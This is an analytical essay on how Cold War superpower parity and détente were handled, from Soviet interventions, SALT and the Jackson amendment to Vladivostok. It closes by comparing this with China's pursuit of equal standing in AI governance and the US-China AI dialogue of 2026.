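Two explanations of this record attribute it to opposite mistakes in American policy. In the first, Soviet leaders concluded from recognition that Washington had accepted their rise and would not resist them. In the second, Washington promised Moscow an equal role and then withheld it, so Moscow set out to take by force the standing it could not get by agreement. A third explanation gives American policy a much smaller role and attributes the interventions to local wars, clients' requests and a sense of duty to fellow revolutionaries. Each implies different things about what Soviet leaders would have said to one another and when they would have acted.

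| Explanation | What it leads one to expect | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition encouraged expansion | Leaders cite American acceptance of equality when they decide to intervene, and do so only after 1972 | Brezhnev cited joint understandings in October 1973, but Moscow had sent thousands of troops to defend Egypt in 1970 |
| Exclusion provoked it | Leaders cite American refusals as a reason to act elsewhere | Strong resentment, but little sign of a decision to retaliate in Africa |
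| Local events and ideology drove it | Crises on the ground set the timing, and leaders discuss the client's survival | A good fit in Angola, Ethiopia and Afghanistan |

The Soviet operation in Egypt in 1970 counts against the theory that American recognition of parity encouraged Soviet intervention. Soviet pilots and missile crews fought Israeli aircraft there two years before Nixon signed the declaration of principles, so Soviet leaders did not need his signature to feel entitled to intervene. They may have felt bolder in the middle of the decade, but American defeat in Vietnam, Watergate and the congressional vote on Angola are more obvious causes than the declaration. Kissinger himself attributed the October letter to Moscow's view that the president was weak, which is a different explanation from American respect for Soviet status.

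Evidence of resentment over exclusion is much easier to find. On 30 October 1973 Dobrynin read Nixon a message in which Brezhnev spoke of "a crisis of confidence". A day earlier, Andropov (1973), in *Personal Letter from the Head of the KGB, Yurii Andropov*, had told Brezhnev that the Americans and Israelis were deliberately delaying the ceasefire, and complained that people were blaming Moscow for a war it had tried to prevent. He advised a slower pace in dealing with the Middle East, because Brezhnev was exhausting himself. He did not propose answering Washington elsewhere, though the letter would have been a natural place to do so if exclusion led directly to expansion.

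The local explanation fits the timing best. The collapse of Portugal's empire, Somalia's invasion of Ethiopia and the murder of Taraki each gave Moscow a choice it had not planned. In Angola and Ethiopia, Moscow also depended on Cuban soldiers, and Castro had his own reasons to fight. Dobrynin later blamed ideology for the invasion of Afghanistan, but the Politburo's refusal to send troops in March 1979 shows that ideology alone had not been enough.

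Local events cannot explain why Moscow accepted some of these opportunities and turned others down. Exclusion from the Middle East talks probably mattered, more by leaving Moscow less to lose from intervening than by provoking it. A Soviet Union that co-chaired a working Middle East peace conference would have risked that role by intervening in the Horn of Africa. Soviet documents in which officials weighed that risk against the benefits of helping Ethiopia would settle the question, as would evidence that Brezhnev offered restraint in Africa in exchange for a place in the talks. In the known records, he asks for partnership but does not offer that trade.

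Washington therefore received little restraint in return for recognition. Brezhnev's efforts to prevent the October war are the best candidate, but his fear of having to rescue Egypt was reason enough to make them. He backed down over the troops after an American alert, and perhaps he had never meant to send them. The assurance about Somalia answered a specific American request. The refusal to invade Afghanistan in March 1979 is the clearest case in which Soviet leaders gave up an intervention for the sake of relations with the West, but it lasted only nine months. Gromyko was thinking then of arms control and China. Washington could still affect both, but it could no longer withhold the declaration that Nixon had signed in 1972.

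## The political cost of equality in the United States and among its allies

Nixon signed the Basic Principles without asking Congress, but the ABM Treaty needed the Senate's consent and the Interim Agreement went to both houses. Senators had little objection to equality itself. On 3 August 1972 they approved the treaty, which set identical limits for both countries, by 88 votes to 2. But many of them disliked the Interim Agreement's freeze, which left the Soviet Union with more missiles.

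### Jackson's amendment

Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator from Washington State whom Nixon had once wanted as Secretary of Defense, led the attack on the freeze. He proposed that Congress approve the Interim Agreement but ask the president to seek a future treaty that would not hold the United States to "levels of intercontinental strategic forces inferior to" the Soviet limits. "What is wrong with parity," he asked on the day of the treaty vote. Arms Control Wonk's *The Jackson Amendment* (2009), by the arms-control analyst Michael Krepon, compares Jackson's request to motherhood and apple pie, since a senator who opposed it would seem to be arguing for inferiority.

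The Senate vote on 14 September was 56 to 35, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 824*. The House accepted the Senate's version eleven days later by 308 to 4, according to Voteview. The request did not bind Nixon, but it gave Jackson a standard for judging whatever Nixon or a later president brought back.

Dobrynin complained to Kissinger while the Senate was still debating the resolution. According to the Office of the Historian's record, he asked how Americans would feel if Moscow attached reservations to a document that Brezhnev and Nixon had signed together. Kissinger said the White House was neutral, but Dobrynin didn't believe him because Hugh Scott, the Republican leader in the Senate, had put his name to the resolution. The Baltimore Sun also doubted that the White House was neutral. In an editorial reprinted in the Congressional Record (1972), it noted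 that the administration had earlier argued that American technology made up for the Soviet lead in numbers. Nixon's officials had defended an unequal agreement in the spring, but by August they seemed to support a senator who said there should never be another.

In *Public Law 92-448* (1972), Congress also endorsed parts of the Basic Principles, including the unilateral advantage clause and the sentence on security and "the principle of equality". Members could vote for both Brezhnev's sentence and Jackson's request because equality could mean so many things. Jackson himself changed his definition during the debate.

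| Version of equality | What had to be equal | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet equal security | All the threats each side faced, including American aircraft near Soviet borders | Soviet medium-range missiles aimed at Western Europe |
| Jackson, 3 August 1972 | Numbers of land-based and sea-based missiles | Bombers, in which the United States led |
| Jackson, 11 and 14 August | Numbers of launchers, taking account of throw weight | The American lead in warheads |
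| Jackson, 7 September | ICBMs, submarine missiles and intercontinental bombers | American aircraft based abroad |

The administration gradually adopted the demand. In his 1974 *Letter From President Nixon to Senator Henry Jackson*, Nixon wrote that he too hoped for "strategic equivalence" and had told his negotiators to take account of throw weight. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, an ally of Jackson's, called the aim "essential equivalence". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, one of his tests was whether Soviet and Third World audiences would perceive the forces as equivalent; he was now worried about how others saw his country's rank, as Soviet leaders had been for years.

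### Vladivostok

Two weeks before President Ford met Brezhnev near Vladivostok on 23 and 24 November 1974, Kissinger suggested to Ford at Camp David that the Soviet Union have more launchers until 1984 in exchange for the United States having more missiles with MIRVs. According to the record at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, Kissinger told Ford that critics on the right would say Moscow could build up its MIRVs, and critics on the left would say the deal was not arms control at all "because it requires us to keep building".

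The first day's talks were mainly about how to make an unequal arrangement look equal. Brezhnev wanted a treaty that allowed each country 2,400 launchers and bombers, along with a letter from Ford promising that the United States would stay 200 below that limit until the end of 1985. Kissinger called the letter "extremely dangerous" and said it might not bind the next president, especially if Congress did not know about it. The Americans proposed instead to write the difference into the treaty and have that difference end before the treaty expired.

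Brezhnev then asked about unequal numbers of both launchers and MIRVs for the whole period. Kissinger replied that he would personally prefer this on strategic grounds, since the last 200 American weapons "would not be very good systems", but that it was impossible at home. Ford agreed with him on the substance and explained that if he accepted unequal numbers, opponents could use them against him and elect a government less committed to détente. Gromyko answered that Soviet citizens would have questions too, about American bases, the nuclear forces of Britain and France, and the fleet in the Mediterranean. Ford offered to give up the American submarine base at Rota in Spain in the mid-1980s.

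Brezhnev then left the room. When he came back, he dropped the letter and offered both countries the same totals for the whole period, 2,400 launchers and bombers each, of which 1,320 could be missiles with MIRVs. According to the Office of the Historian, he said both governments "could easily explain this to our peoples". The joint statement, held at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, based the future treaty on "the principle of equality and equal security", so each government had its own phrase in the text.

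Kissinger's stated preference for unequal numbers matches what he had told Ford in private, which suggests he meant it, though he may have exaggerated it to show Brezhnev how much the Americans were conceding. If he did mean it, the Jackson amendment obliged the United States to give up an advantage it wanted, in MIRVs, in exchange for equal launcher numbers, which it did not especially need.

### What equal totals did to the forces

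Equal totals were easy to defend because anyone could check them. Defending the 1972 freeze meant explaining warheads, accuracy and bombers, but Ford only had to read out two numbers. He did so at a press conference on 2 December, where he called equality "the only basis on which an agreement was possible", according to the White House's *Press Conference No. 5 of the President of the United States* (1974).

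The equal ceiling had less effect on the weapons themselves. In March 1973, American officials were using a count of about 2,260 launchers and bombers for the United States and about 2,500 for the Soviet Union. On that count, a ceiling of 2,400 would have made the Soviets retire about 100 and let the Americans add about 140. Kissinger told Brezhnev that, to reach the ceiling, Washington would slightly delay its new Trident submarines and B-1 bombers and keep some old B-52s and Polaris submarines. Ford told reporters that the United States had "an obligation to stay up to that ceiling".

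Under the *Aide-Mémoire* published by the Office of the Historian, each country could choose its own mix of missiles and bombers but could not build new ICBM silos. Each missile carried by a bomber would count towards the limit of 2,400 if its range exceeded 600 kilometres. The terms did not limit throw weight or the number of warheads on each missile, and a reporter asked Ford how he could call this a cap on the arms race. Ford said that American officers had chosen smaller, more accurate missiles years before and were free to ask for larger ones. Aviation Week (1974) wrote that both countries could do "pretty much what they already contemplated". Ford argued more persuasively that the ceilings were lower than the forces he would otherwise have expected in 1985, but that comparison depended on a forecast.

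Kissinger soon asked Congress for restraint, warning that a divisive debate would convince Moscow that détente faced insurmountable difficulties in the United States (NZPA-Reuter, *Nuclear treaty support sought*).

### SALT II and the argument over appearances

The two countries did not sign the treaty until June 1979. It limited each side to the Vladivostok total of 2,400 and would have lowered that limit to 2,250. The preamble, as printed by the National Academies, repeated the phrase "equality and equal security". Supporters could say that the two countries had the same ceiling on their long-range forces for the first time, as Jackson had asked.

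Jackson and his allies were not satisfied. The treaty let the Soviet Union keep about 300 launchers for its heaviest missiles, a type the United States did not have. The American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *The United States and SALT* (1979) includes part of *The SALT Syndrome*, a film that television stations showed more than 500 times. The narrator says that the treaty "only appears to be equal" and that it fails Jackson's test. One speaker in the film calls it "appeasement in its purest form".

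The Heritage Foundation's *SALT II* explains why the equal ceilings failed to end the dispute. Supporters thought the two forces were already equal in power, so they could accept the ceilings as fair despite small differences within the totals. Opponents thought the United States was falling behind, so every difference mattered to them, and the same ceilings could look like a disguise for Soviet superiority. The treaty always left some measure unequal, so a senator could also demand equality in that measure.

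Carter asked the Senate to put SALT II aside after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and it never came to a vote. Ronald Reagan had called the treaty "fatally flawed" as a candidate but pledged as president not to undercut it. He gave up its limits in 1986 but kept equality as a standard for American forces. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, he said that the United States would not deploy more strategic launchers or ballistic-missile warheads than the Soviet Union unless the threat changed significantly.

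### Trade and emigration

The trade agreement of October 1972 promised the Soviet Union most-favoured-nation status, which means the ordinary tariffs a country charges most of its trading partners. Congress had to approve this status. Jackson and Charles Vanik, a Democratic congressman from Ohio, wrote an amendment to the trade bill that denied ordinary tariffs and government credits to communist countries that restricted emigration. They were mainly concerned about Soviet Jews, many of whom could not get permission to leave.

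For Moscow, this was a matter of both money and status. The first of the Basic Principles had listed equality alongside non-interference in internal affairs, but American law would now make ordinary trade treatment depend on a Soviet domestic policy. Kissinger told Ford at Camp David that the terms looked "like a humiliation to them". He also thought the Soviets were getting a poor bargain, because they would receive only 300 million dollars in credits over two years and ordinary tariffs for 18 months. Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, had lent them 360 million at once. Ford signed the bill in January 1975, and Moscow cancelled the trade agreement.

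Jackson had a serious case, since credits and lower tariffs were favours and Congress had as much right to set conditions on them as Kissinger had when he held back trade to get help over Vietnam. But Kissinger's private conditions let Moscow comply without admitting it, and he could relax them when it did. A public law showed every other government that the Soviet Union had to change its conduct at home to get what most countries received routinely. It also deprived Kissinger of an incentive to offer Moscow. He reminded Ford that in 1972 he could "give or withhold a billion in credits". Kissinger had an interest in blaming Congress for détente's troubles, but the State Department's Office of the Historian also found that Congress, and Jackson in particular, often limited what he could do.

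### Ford drops the word

In the summer of 1975 Ford declined to meet Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who had described Soviet labour camps in *The Gulag Archipelago* and whom the Soviet government had deported. A White House spokesman said a meeting would be inconsistent with détente. Jackson accused the administration of siding with the Soviets against freedom of speech, and the New York Times asked whether Ford knew "the difference between détente and appeasement". Weeks later Ford signed the Helsinki accords, which many Americans took as acceptance of Soviet rule in Eastern Europe. The State Department's secret history of the summits, held at the Reagan Library, lists the result of the Helsinki meeting in its table of contents as "A Domestic Setback for the President and Detente".

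Ford dismissed Schlesinger in November, and Schlesinger told the Washington Post that Kissinger was "always tough with everybody except the Russians". By then Reagan was about to challenge Ford for the Republican nomination, and Cuban troops were winning the war in Angola with Soviet arms. In March 1976 Ford told a campaign audience that "we are going to forget the use of the word detente". The White House said the policy had not changed, but it had become a political liability for Ford.

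### Did equality excuse the Soviet system?

These quarrels reflected a deeper objection, which conservatives later summed up as "moral equivalence". The Basic Principles described the two governments in the same words and gave them the same rights and duties. Nothing in the text indicated that one held elections and the other imprisoned its critics. By signing it with Brezhnev, Nixon seemed to treat this difference as morally unimportant.

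In *Soviet Style Detente*, a Heritage Foundation paper, Baroch (1978) made a related complaint about the term "peaceful coexistence". Nixon had written in 1962 that Khrushchev used it to mean peace for the communist world and competition only outside it, yet ten years later he signed a declaration based on the term. Baroch also cited a 1973 article in a Soviet journal on American affairs, which argued that executive agreements signed by a president are as binding as ratified treaties and form part of American law. He concluded that Moscow considered the declaration such an agreement. Kissinger maintained that the declaration had no legal force.

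Kissinger's general reply was that recognizing Soviet power did not mean approving of the Soviet Union. In a speech during the October war of 1973, he set conditions, saying that Washington would oppose any country's attempt at predominance and any use of détente to weaken American alliances or as cover for stirring up conflicts elsewhere. He asked of the superiority that critics wanted back, "What do you do with it?" He also said the Helsinki accords restrained the country with the largest army in Europe more than they restrained the democracies.

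The text supports Kissinger's reading better than his critics'. The first principle says that differences in ideology and social systems are no obstacle to normal relations, which leaves open whether one system is better. But the critics were right that the wording would be useful to Moscow. In 1978, when Carter criticized Soviet treatment of dissidents, *Pravda* objected to "impermissible outbursts against the social system of the USSR". The declaration did not stop Carter from speaking or Congress from passing Jackson-Vanik, so the political harm was mostly that it let opponents criticize the president who had signed it.

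Later defenders argued that the United States never gave détente a full chance. *Politics*, a 1982 retrospective in the Christian Science Monitor, lists what Moscow failed to get: the promised trade, a ratified SALT II and the joint management of world affairs it had expected parity to bring. The Soviet-born scholar Dimitri Simes told the paper that Washington was "demonstrating hostility from a position of weakness" when it could have been generous from strength. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, blamed Soviet leaders for thinking they could have both détente and a fundamental shift in the balance of power. Gorbachev gave this view some support in his memoirs, writing that Moscow had sought military supremacy and that the arms race gained momentum even after parity. He had reasons to be hard on his predecessors, but his account makes it doubtful that more trade would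 have slowed the missile programmes, though it might have given Moscow more to lose by intervening in Africa.

### Allies, China and the fear of joint rule

American allies had their own reasons to dislike the declaration. Nixon and Kissinger had negotiated it without them, and if the two strongest powers agreed on general rules, they might also settle European questions without them. In July 1972 the New York Times reported, in an article Baroch cites, that NATO officials were "baffled" and "bitter" about the acceptance of peaceful coexistence.

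Parity itself worried the European allies more. NATO's defence rested on an American threat to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet army attacked Western Europe. Once Soviet missiles could destroy American cities in reply, Europeans had to wonder whether a president would carry out the threat. SALT did not create this problem, but it limited only intercontinental weapons and left the Soviet medium-range missiles aimed at Europe unrestricted. Schmidt made this argument publicly in London in 1977, and two years later NATO agreed to deploy new American missiles in Europe, partly in response.

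Washington calmed its allies chiefly by refusing to count American aircraft in Europe, or British and French forces, under the Vladivostok limits. Firmage and Henry, two legal scholars who reviewed the terms, note both omissions and consider the exclusion of the American aircraft an advantage for the United States. Gromyko's list of questions to Ford shows how unfair this seemed in Moscow.

Brezhnev kept pressing for a partnership that would have confirmed the suspicions of China and the American allies. By November 1974 he had proposed that if either superpower or one of its allies suffered a nuclear attack, the other superpower would come to its aid. Kissinger told Ford that this was in effect an alliance, "really directed against China". He called the proposal clever but obviously unacceptable. It was clever, he said, because other countries would rush to become allies for the protection.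 He still advised that Ford might not want to reject it at Vladivostok.

Ford followed the advice. On the first day, Brezhnev suggested that they become allies in nuclear weapons and predicted that their joint strength would suffice for 200 years. Ford answered, "Let's do it step by step." The next day Brezhnev proposed a treaty in which the two countries would promise not to use nuclear weapons against each other or anyone else. According to a summary of the official memorandum of the conversation, Ford expressed interest and asked whether the treaty would cover tactical as well as strategic attacks. Ford's polite interest kept the arms talks friendly, but it would have alarmed the Chinese.

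While Brezhnev was out of the room on the first day, Gromyko asked Kissinger whether he would brief the Chinese, whom he was about to visit. Kissinger said that any success at Vladivostok would make them unhappy and that he would tell them nothing beyond the published results. Gromyko had reason to ask, because Kissinger had quickly told Beijing about Brezhnev's offer at Zavidovo the year before. Kissinger then discussed with Gromyko the future of Japan, an American ally where Ford had just made a state visit. He said that Washington would view close relations between China and Japan "with great misgivings", and that Japan's prime minister would resign within 48 hours of Ford's departure.

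## China's claim to equal standing in AI governance

In the 1970s China stood to lose from American recognition of Soviet equality, because that recognition confirmed how far both superpowers ranked above all other states. Forty years later Chinese leaders asked Washington for similar recognition of China, and since 2023 they have also proposed ways to govern artificial intelligence (AI). It is unclear whether they want co-equal standing, meaning treatment as the equal of the United States in setting the rules for AI. Much of what they ask for is equality among all states, and they have refused to join nuclear arms talks as a peer of the United States and Russia.

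### The "new model" of 2012

In February 2012 Xi Jinping, who was about to become China's leader, visited Washington and proposed a new type of relationship between major countries. In June 2013, at the Sunnylands estate in California, he explained to President Barack Obama that this meant no conflict or confrontation, mutual respect, and win-win cooperation. The word *daguo* in Xi's phrase can mean "great power" or "major country", and Chinese officials settled on the second, more modest translation.

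Xi was mainly demanding "mutual respect", which Chinese officials took to cover each country's political system and its "core interests". For Beijing, these interests include Taiwan and the rule of the Communist Party. Xi also pointed out that rising and established powers had often gone to war, and offered to help avoid a repetition. An American president who accepted would have acknowledged that China was the rising power that mattered.

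Obama's officials adopted part of the language. In March 2013 Tom Donilon, his national security adviser, spoke of a new model of relations between an existing power and an emerging one, a formula that still put the United States first. That November his successor, Susan Rice, went further, saying the administration wanted to "operationalize" a new model of major power relations. She meant managing competition and cooperating where interests overlapped, and did not endorse China's core interests. Three days later China declared an air defence identification zone over part of the East China Sea, including islands that Japan administers, and told foreign aircraft to identify themselves there.

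American officials largely stopped using the phrase during 2014. They worried that Beijing would quote it as consent to its position on Taiwan and its maritime claims. Japan and other Asian allies suspected, much as NATO governments had in 1972, that the two large powers were settling their region's affairs without them. China had also offered little in return beyond a general promise to avoid conflict. Obama had never signed a text containing the phrase, so his officials could withdraw it by no longer saying it, which was not possible with the signed Basic Principles.

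Rex Tillerson, Donald Trump's first secretary of state, repeated Xi's whole formula in Beijing in March 2017. It did not become American policy, but Chinese officials never gave it up. Since 2021 Xi has asked the United States for mutual respect, peaceful coexistence and win-win cooperation. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry applied the same three principles to talks in September 2026. Brezhnev also used the phrase "peaceful coexistence", although Chinese diplomats have had their own version since the 1950s.

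### China's proposals for AI, 2023 to 2025

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at a forum in Beijing for countries in the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. A day earlier, the United States had tightened its controls on selling advanced AI chips to China. Two weeks later, Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park.

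In the initiative, China claimed that every country, whatever its size, strength or social system, has an equal right to develop and use AI. It opposed ideological blocs, technological monopolies and the disruption of supply chains. It also asked for a larger voice for developing countries and for discussions within the United Nations on an international body to govern AI.

This is the sovereign equality that the eleventh of the Basic Principles extended to all states, and it gives China no higher rank than any other country. It would have had practical value, since the American chip controls would violate a rule against obstructing other countries' AI. But by drafting principles for the whole world, China was also presenting itself as a leader, and Xi did so in front of an audience that already looked to China for roads and loans.

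China had a less distinctive role at the AI summits. Its vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, went to Bletchley Park, where China signed the declaration alongside the United States. China took part in the Seoul summit in May 2024 but did not sign the ministerial statement. In Paris in February 2025, it signed the final statement, which the United States and Britain refused to sign. The hosts treated China as an important participant among many, and nobody proposed that it run the process jointly with Washington.

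China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe AI at the United Nations in March 2024, and the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one that July on helping poorer countries build AI skills and infrastructure.

Direct talks went less well. President Joe Biden and Xi had agreed to hold them, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese protested against American restrictions and said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing the technology. The two delegations issued no joint statement and held no further round while Biden was in office.

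Biden and Xi did reach one agreement in Lima that November, affirming "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). It gave both governments the same duty without comparing their arsenals or limiting any weapons. China could therefore accept it while refusing to discuss the size of its nuclear force.

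China made its most ambitious proposal on 26 July 2025, when Premier Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan the same day, which again gave the United Nations the central role. Three days earlier the Trump administration had published its own action plan, *Winning the Race*, which aimed in part to counter Chinese influence in the international bodies that deal with AI.

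The proposed organization is a clearer bid for status than the 2023 initiative, because the host of an international body gains standing that ordinary members lack. The proposal resembles what Larson and Shevchenko call social creativity. China would lead in sharing AI with poorer countries, where the United States had shown less interest in competing, and it would need recognition from those countries more than from Washington. Xi promoted the organization again in November 2025, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in South Korea. China's published list of eight outcomes from his 2026 visit to Washington does not mention the organization, so he either left it out of his bargaining with Trump or got nothing for it.

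### Three meetings in 2026

In May 2026, Trump made the first visit to Beijing by an American president since 2017. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), he and Xi agreed to build a constructive relationship "of strategic stability". Arms controllers use that term for a nuclear balance in which neither side gains by striking first, and for decades they applied it mainly to Washington and Moscow. The fact sheet lists aircraft orders, farm exports and new boards for trade and investment, but has no item on AI.

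The two governments nevertheless agreed after the summit to hold new talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported in July that they had announced few details. Concern had grown in both capitals since April, when the American company Anthropic revealed Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. Chow also reported that Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat in Beijing, told an event in San Francisco that she favoured talks because Americans would learn how China was developing AI and where it was vulnerable. That reason would apply to any capable rival, whether or not Americans respected it.

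In September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York to prepare for Xi's visit, and American officials proposed a way for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that threatened national security. China's Commerce Ministry counted this round as the first AI dialogue, held through the two countries' trade consultations. In 1972 Nixon and Kissinger had managed arms control themselves and left trade until last, whereas in 2026 the issue of AI reached the leaders through the officials who handled tariffs.

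Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, with an exchange to follow in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthrough in the visit, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. Lonergan points out that the AI measures have no verification or enforcement and leave the balance of AI power unchanged. She classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other, rather than arms control.

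The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, during an APEC summit that Xi was hosting. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Trump had met Xi at the airport in September, so the two receptions were now equal. Trump called it a "win" for both countries. As host, Xi was also granting status, and Trump was visibly pleased.

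### The two accounts compared

The two governments have not published a joint text like the Basic Principles, so the signs of rank must come from their separate statements. In the table, the American wording for May comes from the White House's fact sheet. The September wording comes from *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news report with both governments' statements, and from Xinhua's list. The rest comes from Bessent and from Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

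| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the relationship | "fairness and reciprocity" (May) | "respect, fairness, and reciprocity" (September) |
| Name of the AI talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Their subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
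| The two countries | "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers" (Bessent) | "two major countries" (Xi) |
| Human control, November | Humans in all military decisions (Bessent) | AI "always remains under human control" |

The clearest difference is over the word "respect", and it goes back to the new model of 2012. Bessent left the word out again on 10 November, when he told an audience in New York that he wanted a relationship based on "balance and reciprocity" (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The title of the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) for September likewise uses "Fair and Reciprocal". Americans have a reason to prefer these words, since reciprocity lets each side measure what it gets, while respect, in Chinese usage, extends to Taiwan. In Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi told Trump to "do the right thing" on Taiwan, and Trump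 said the United States did not support Taiwan's independence. The omission may also be a matter of emphasis, because both fact sheets were written mainly for American voters interested in trade.

Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and had his government replace it with "super intelligence". CBS News reported that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese list uses only "AI". Beijing had no obvious stake in the choice. Declining to adopt an American president's term may have been a small assertion of equality, but it may equally have been ordinary translation practice.

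The rest of the September wording on AI is almost identical and gives both countries the same right to raise risks and the same use of the incident channel. However, American officials had proposed the notification arrangement, and it gives China no say in how the United States regulates its own companies.

Bessent was explaining why transparency mattered between "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world", and he did not present the phrase as an acknowledgement of anything. Still, it contains both senses of status that Renshon distinguishes, membership in a group and rank within it. Bessent placed China in a group of two that excluded Britain, France, Japan and everyone else, and ranked it second. Nixon, who had not wanted the United States to look like "Number 2", would have understood the appeal of publicly ranking it first.

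Chinese officials object more to the idea of a race than to the number that assumes one, whereas a Soviet leader would probably have objected to the number itself. *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), a commentary in the state weekly Beijing Review, argues that talk of an AI race makes acceleration look like the only rational choice for both countries, since each expects the other to exploit any restraint. The argument has merit whoever makes it, but it also suits a country in second place, because rejecting the idea of a race means rejecting the ranking.

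Xi's phrase "two major countries" avoids ranking them. It repeats the vocabulary of 2012, and this time an American president heard it without objecting. Trump's warmth was mostly personal. He told Xi that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Such recognition commits Trump's successor to even less than Rice's speech committed Obama's successor.

### What came of the November exchange

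Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue would advance in Shenzhen. He expected the two sides to compare their methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due, and noted that nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

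The Chinese account of the meeting on 19 November mentions neither the exchange nor the channel. Xi called for more communication and coordination on the safety risks of AI, and the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

Bessent reported the only specific result. He told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he counted this among the main achievements of the trip. Such an agreement would go well beyond the 2024 Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Bessent also spoke of "major military actions", which would not cover smaller ones. The Chinese account mentions only Xi speaking of human control in general, not an agreement about armed forces. The two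 leaders probably said similar things, and Bessent may have described that as an agreement.

In October, experts had set modest goals for the November round. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, hoped it would produce a structured, continuing dialogue and a way to communicate across borders about fast-moving incidents. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, thought arms control was the wrong framework at this stage because the two countries saw the risks differently and lacked the data. China's published account of Shenzhen records neither of the results Sheehan wanted.

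Trump also limited what any dialogue could lead to. At the APEC meeting he opposed global regulation that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In 1972 Washington wanted limits on missiles and had to decide whether to accept Moscow as an equal party to them. An equal say in the rules for AI is worth much less if the United States does not want global rules. The dialogue also did not shield China from American restrictions. Three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips. After the meeting, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

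### Does China want to share the top rank?

Xi has passed up some easy opportunities to be acknowledged as Washington's equal, which suggests that this may not be his main aim. Before meeting him in South Korea in October 2025, Trump announced that the "G2" was about to convene, using a name for a world led by the two countries. Brezhnev would have welcomed such recognition, but the Chinese Foreign Ministry did not take up the term and spoke instead of a multipolar world. Premier Wen Jiabao had likewise dismissed the idea of joint leadership in 2009.

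China calls itself a developing country, although its economy is the second largest in the world. The label once brought mainly practical benefits, such as easier terms in trade agreements. In September 2025 Li Qiang said that China would no longer seek such terms in new World Trade Organization negotiations, but China's leaders kept the label. They evidently value it for more than the trade concessions, because it supports their claim to speak for the Global South, the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America.

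China makes the same appeal in its AI diplomacy. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen summit, a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains. According to *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (曾, 2026), a Chinese report of the briefing, spokeswoman Mao Ning answered that AI was the common wealth of all humanity and that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed circles. Having taken this position, China would find it hard to ask publicly for an exclusive arrangement with the United States.

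Yet this language may hide an ambition as well as express a conviction. Brezhnev's closeness to Nixon hurt his standing among revolutionaries, and Xi would run a similar risk with poorer countries if he accepted the title of co-leader. He can avoid that risk by declining the title while accepting the treatment a co-leader would receive. At Shenzhen he received an American president with unusual honours, chaired a meeting with the leaders of the other two largest nuclear powers, and told them that "major countries shoulder special responsibilities".

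That meeting, the first of the Chinese, Russian and American leaders together, is the best recent evidence of the rank China claims. *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (Xiong, 2026), a report from the state news agency, says Xi asked for peaceful coexistence and respect for each country's social system, core interests and red lines. Brezhnev could have made most of the same requests. Trump said the three countries had a special responsibility as nuclear powers, while Xi based their special position on victory in the Second World War and permanent seats on the Security Council. China holds its seat on the same terms as the other two, regardless of the size of its arsenal.

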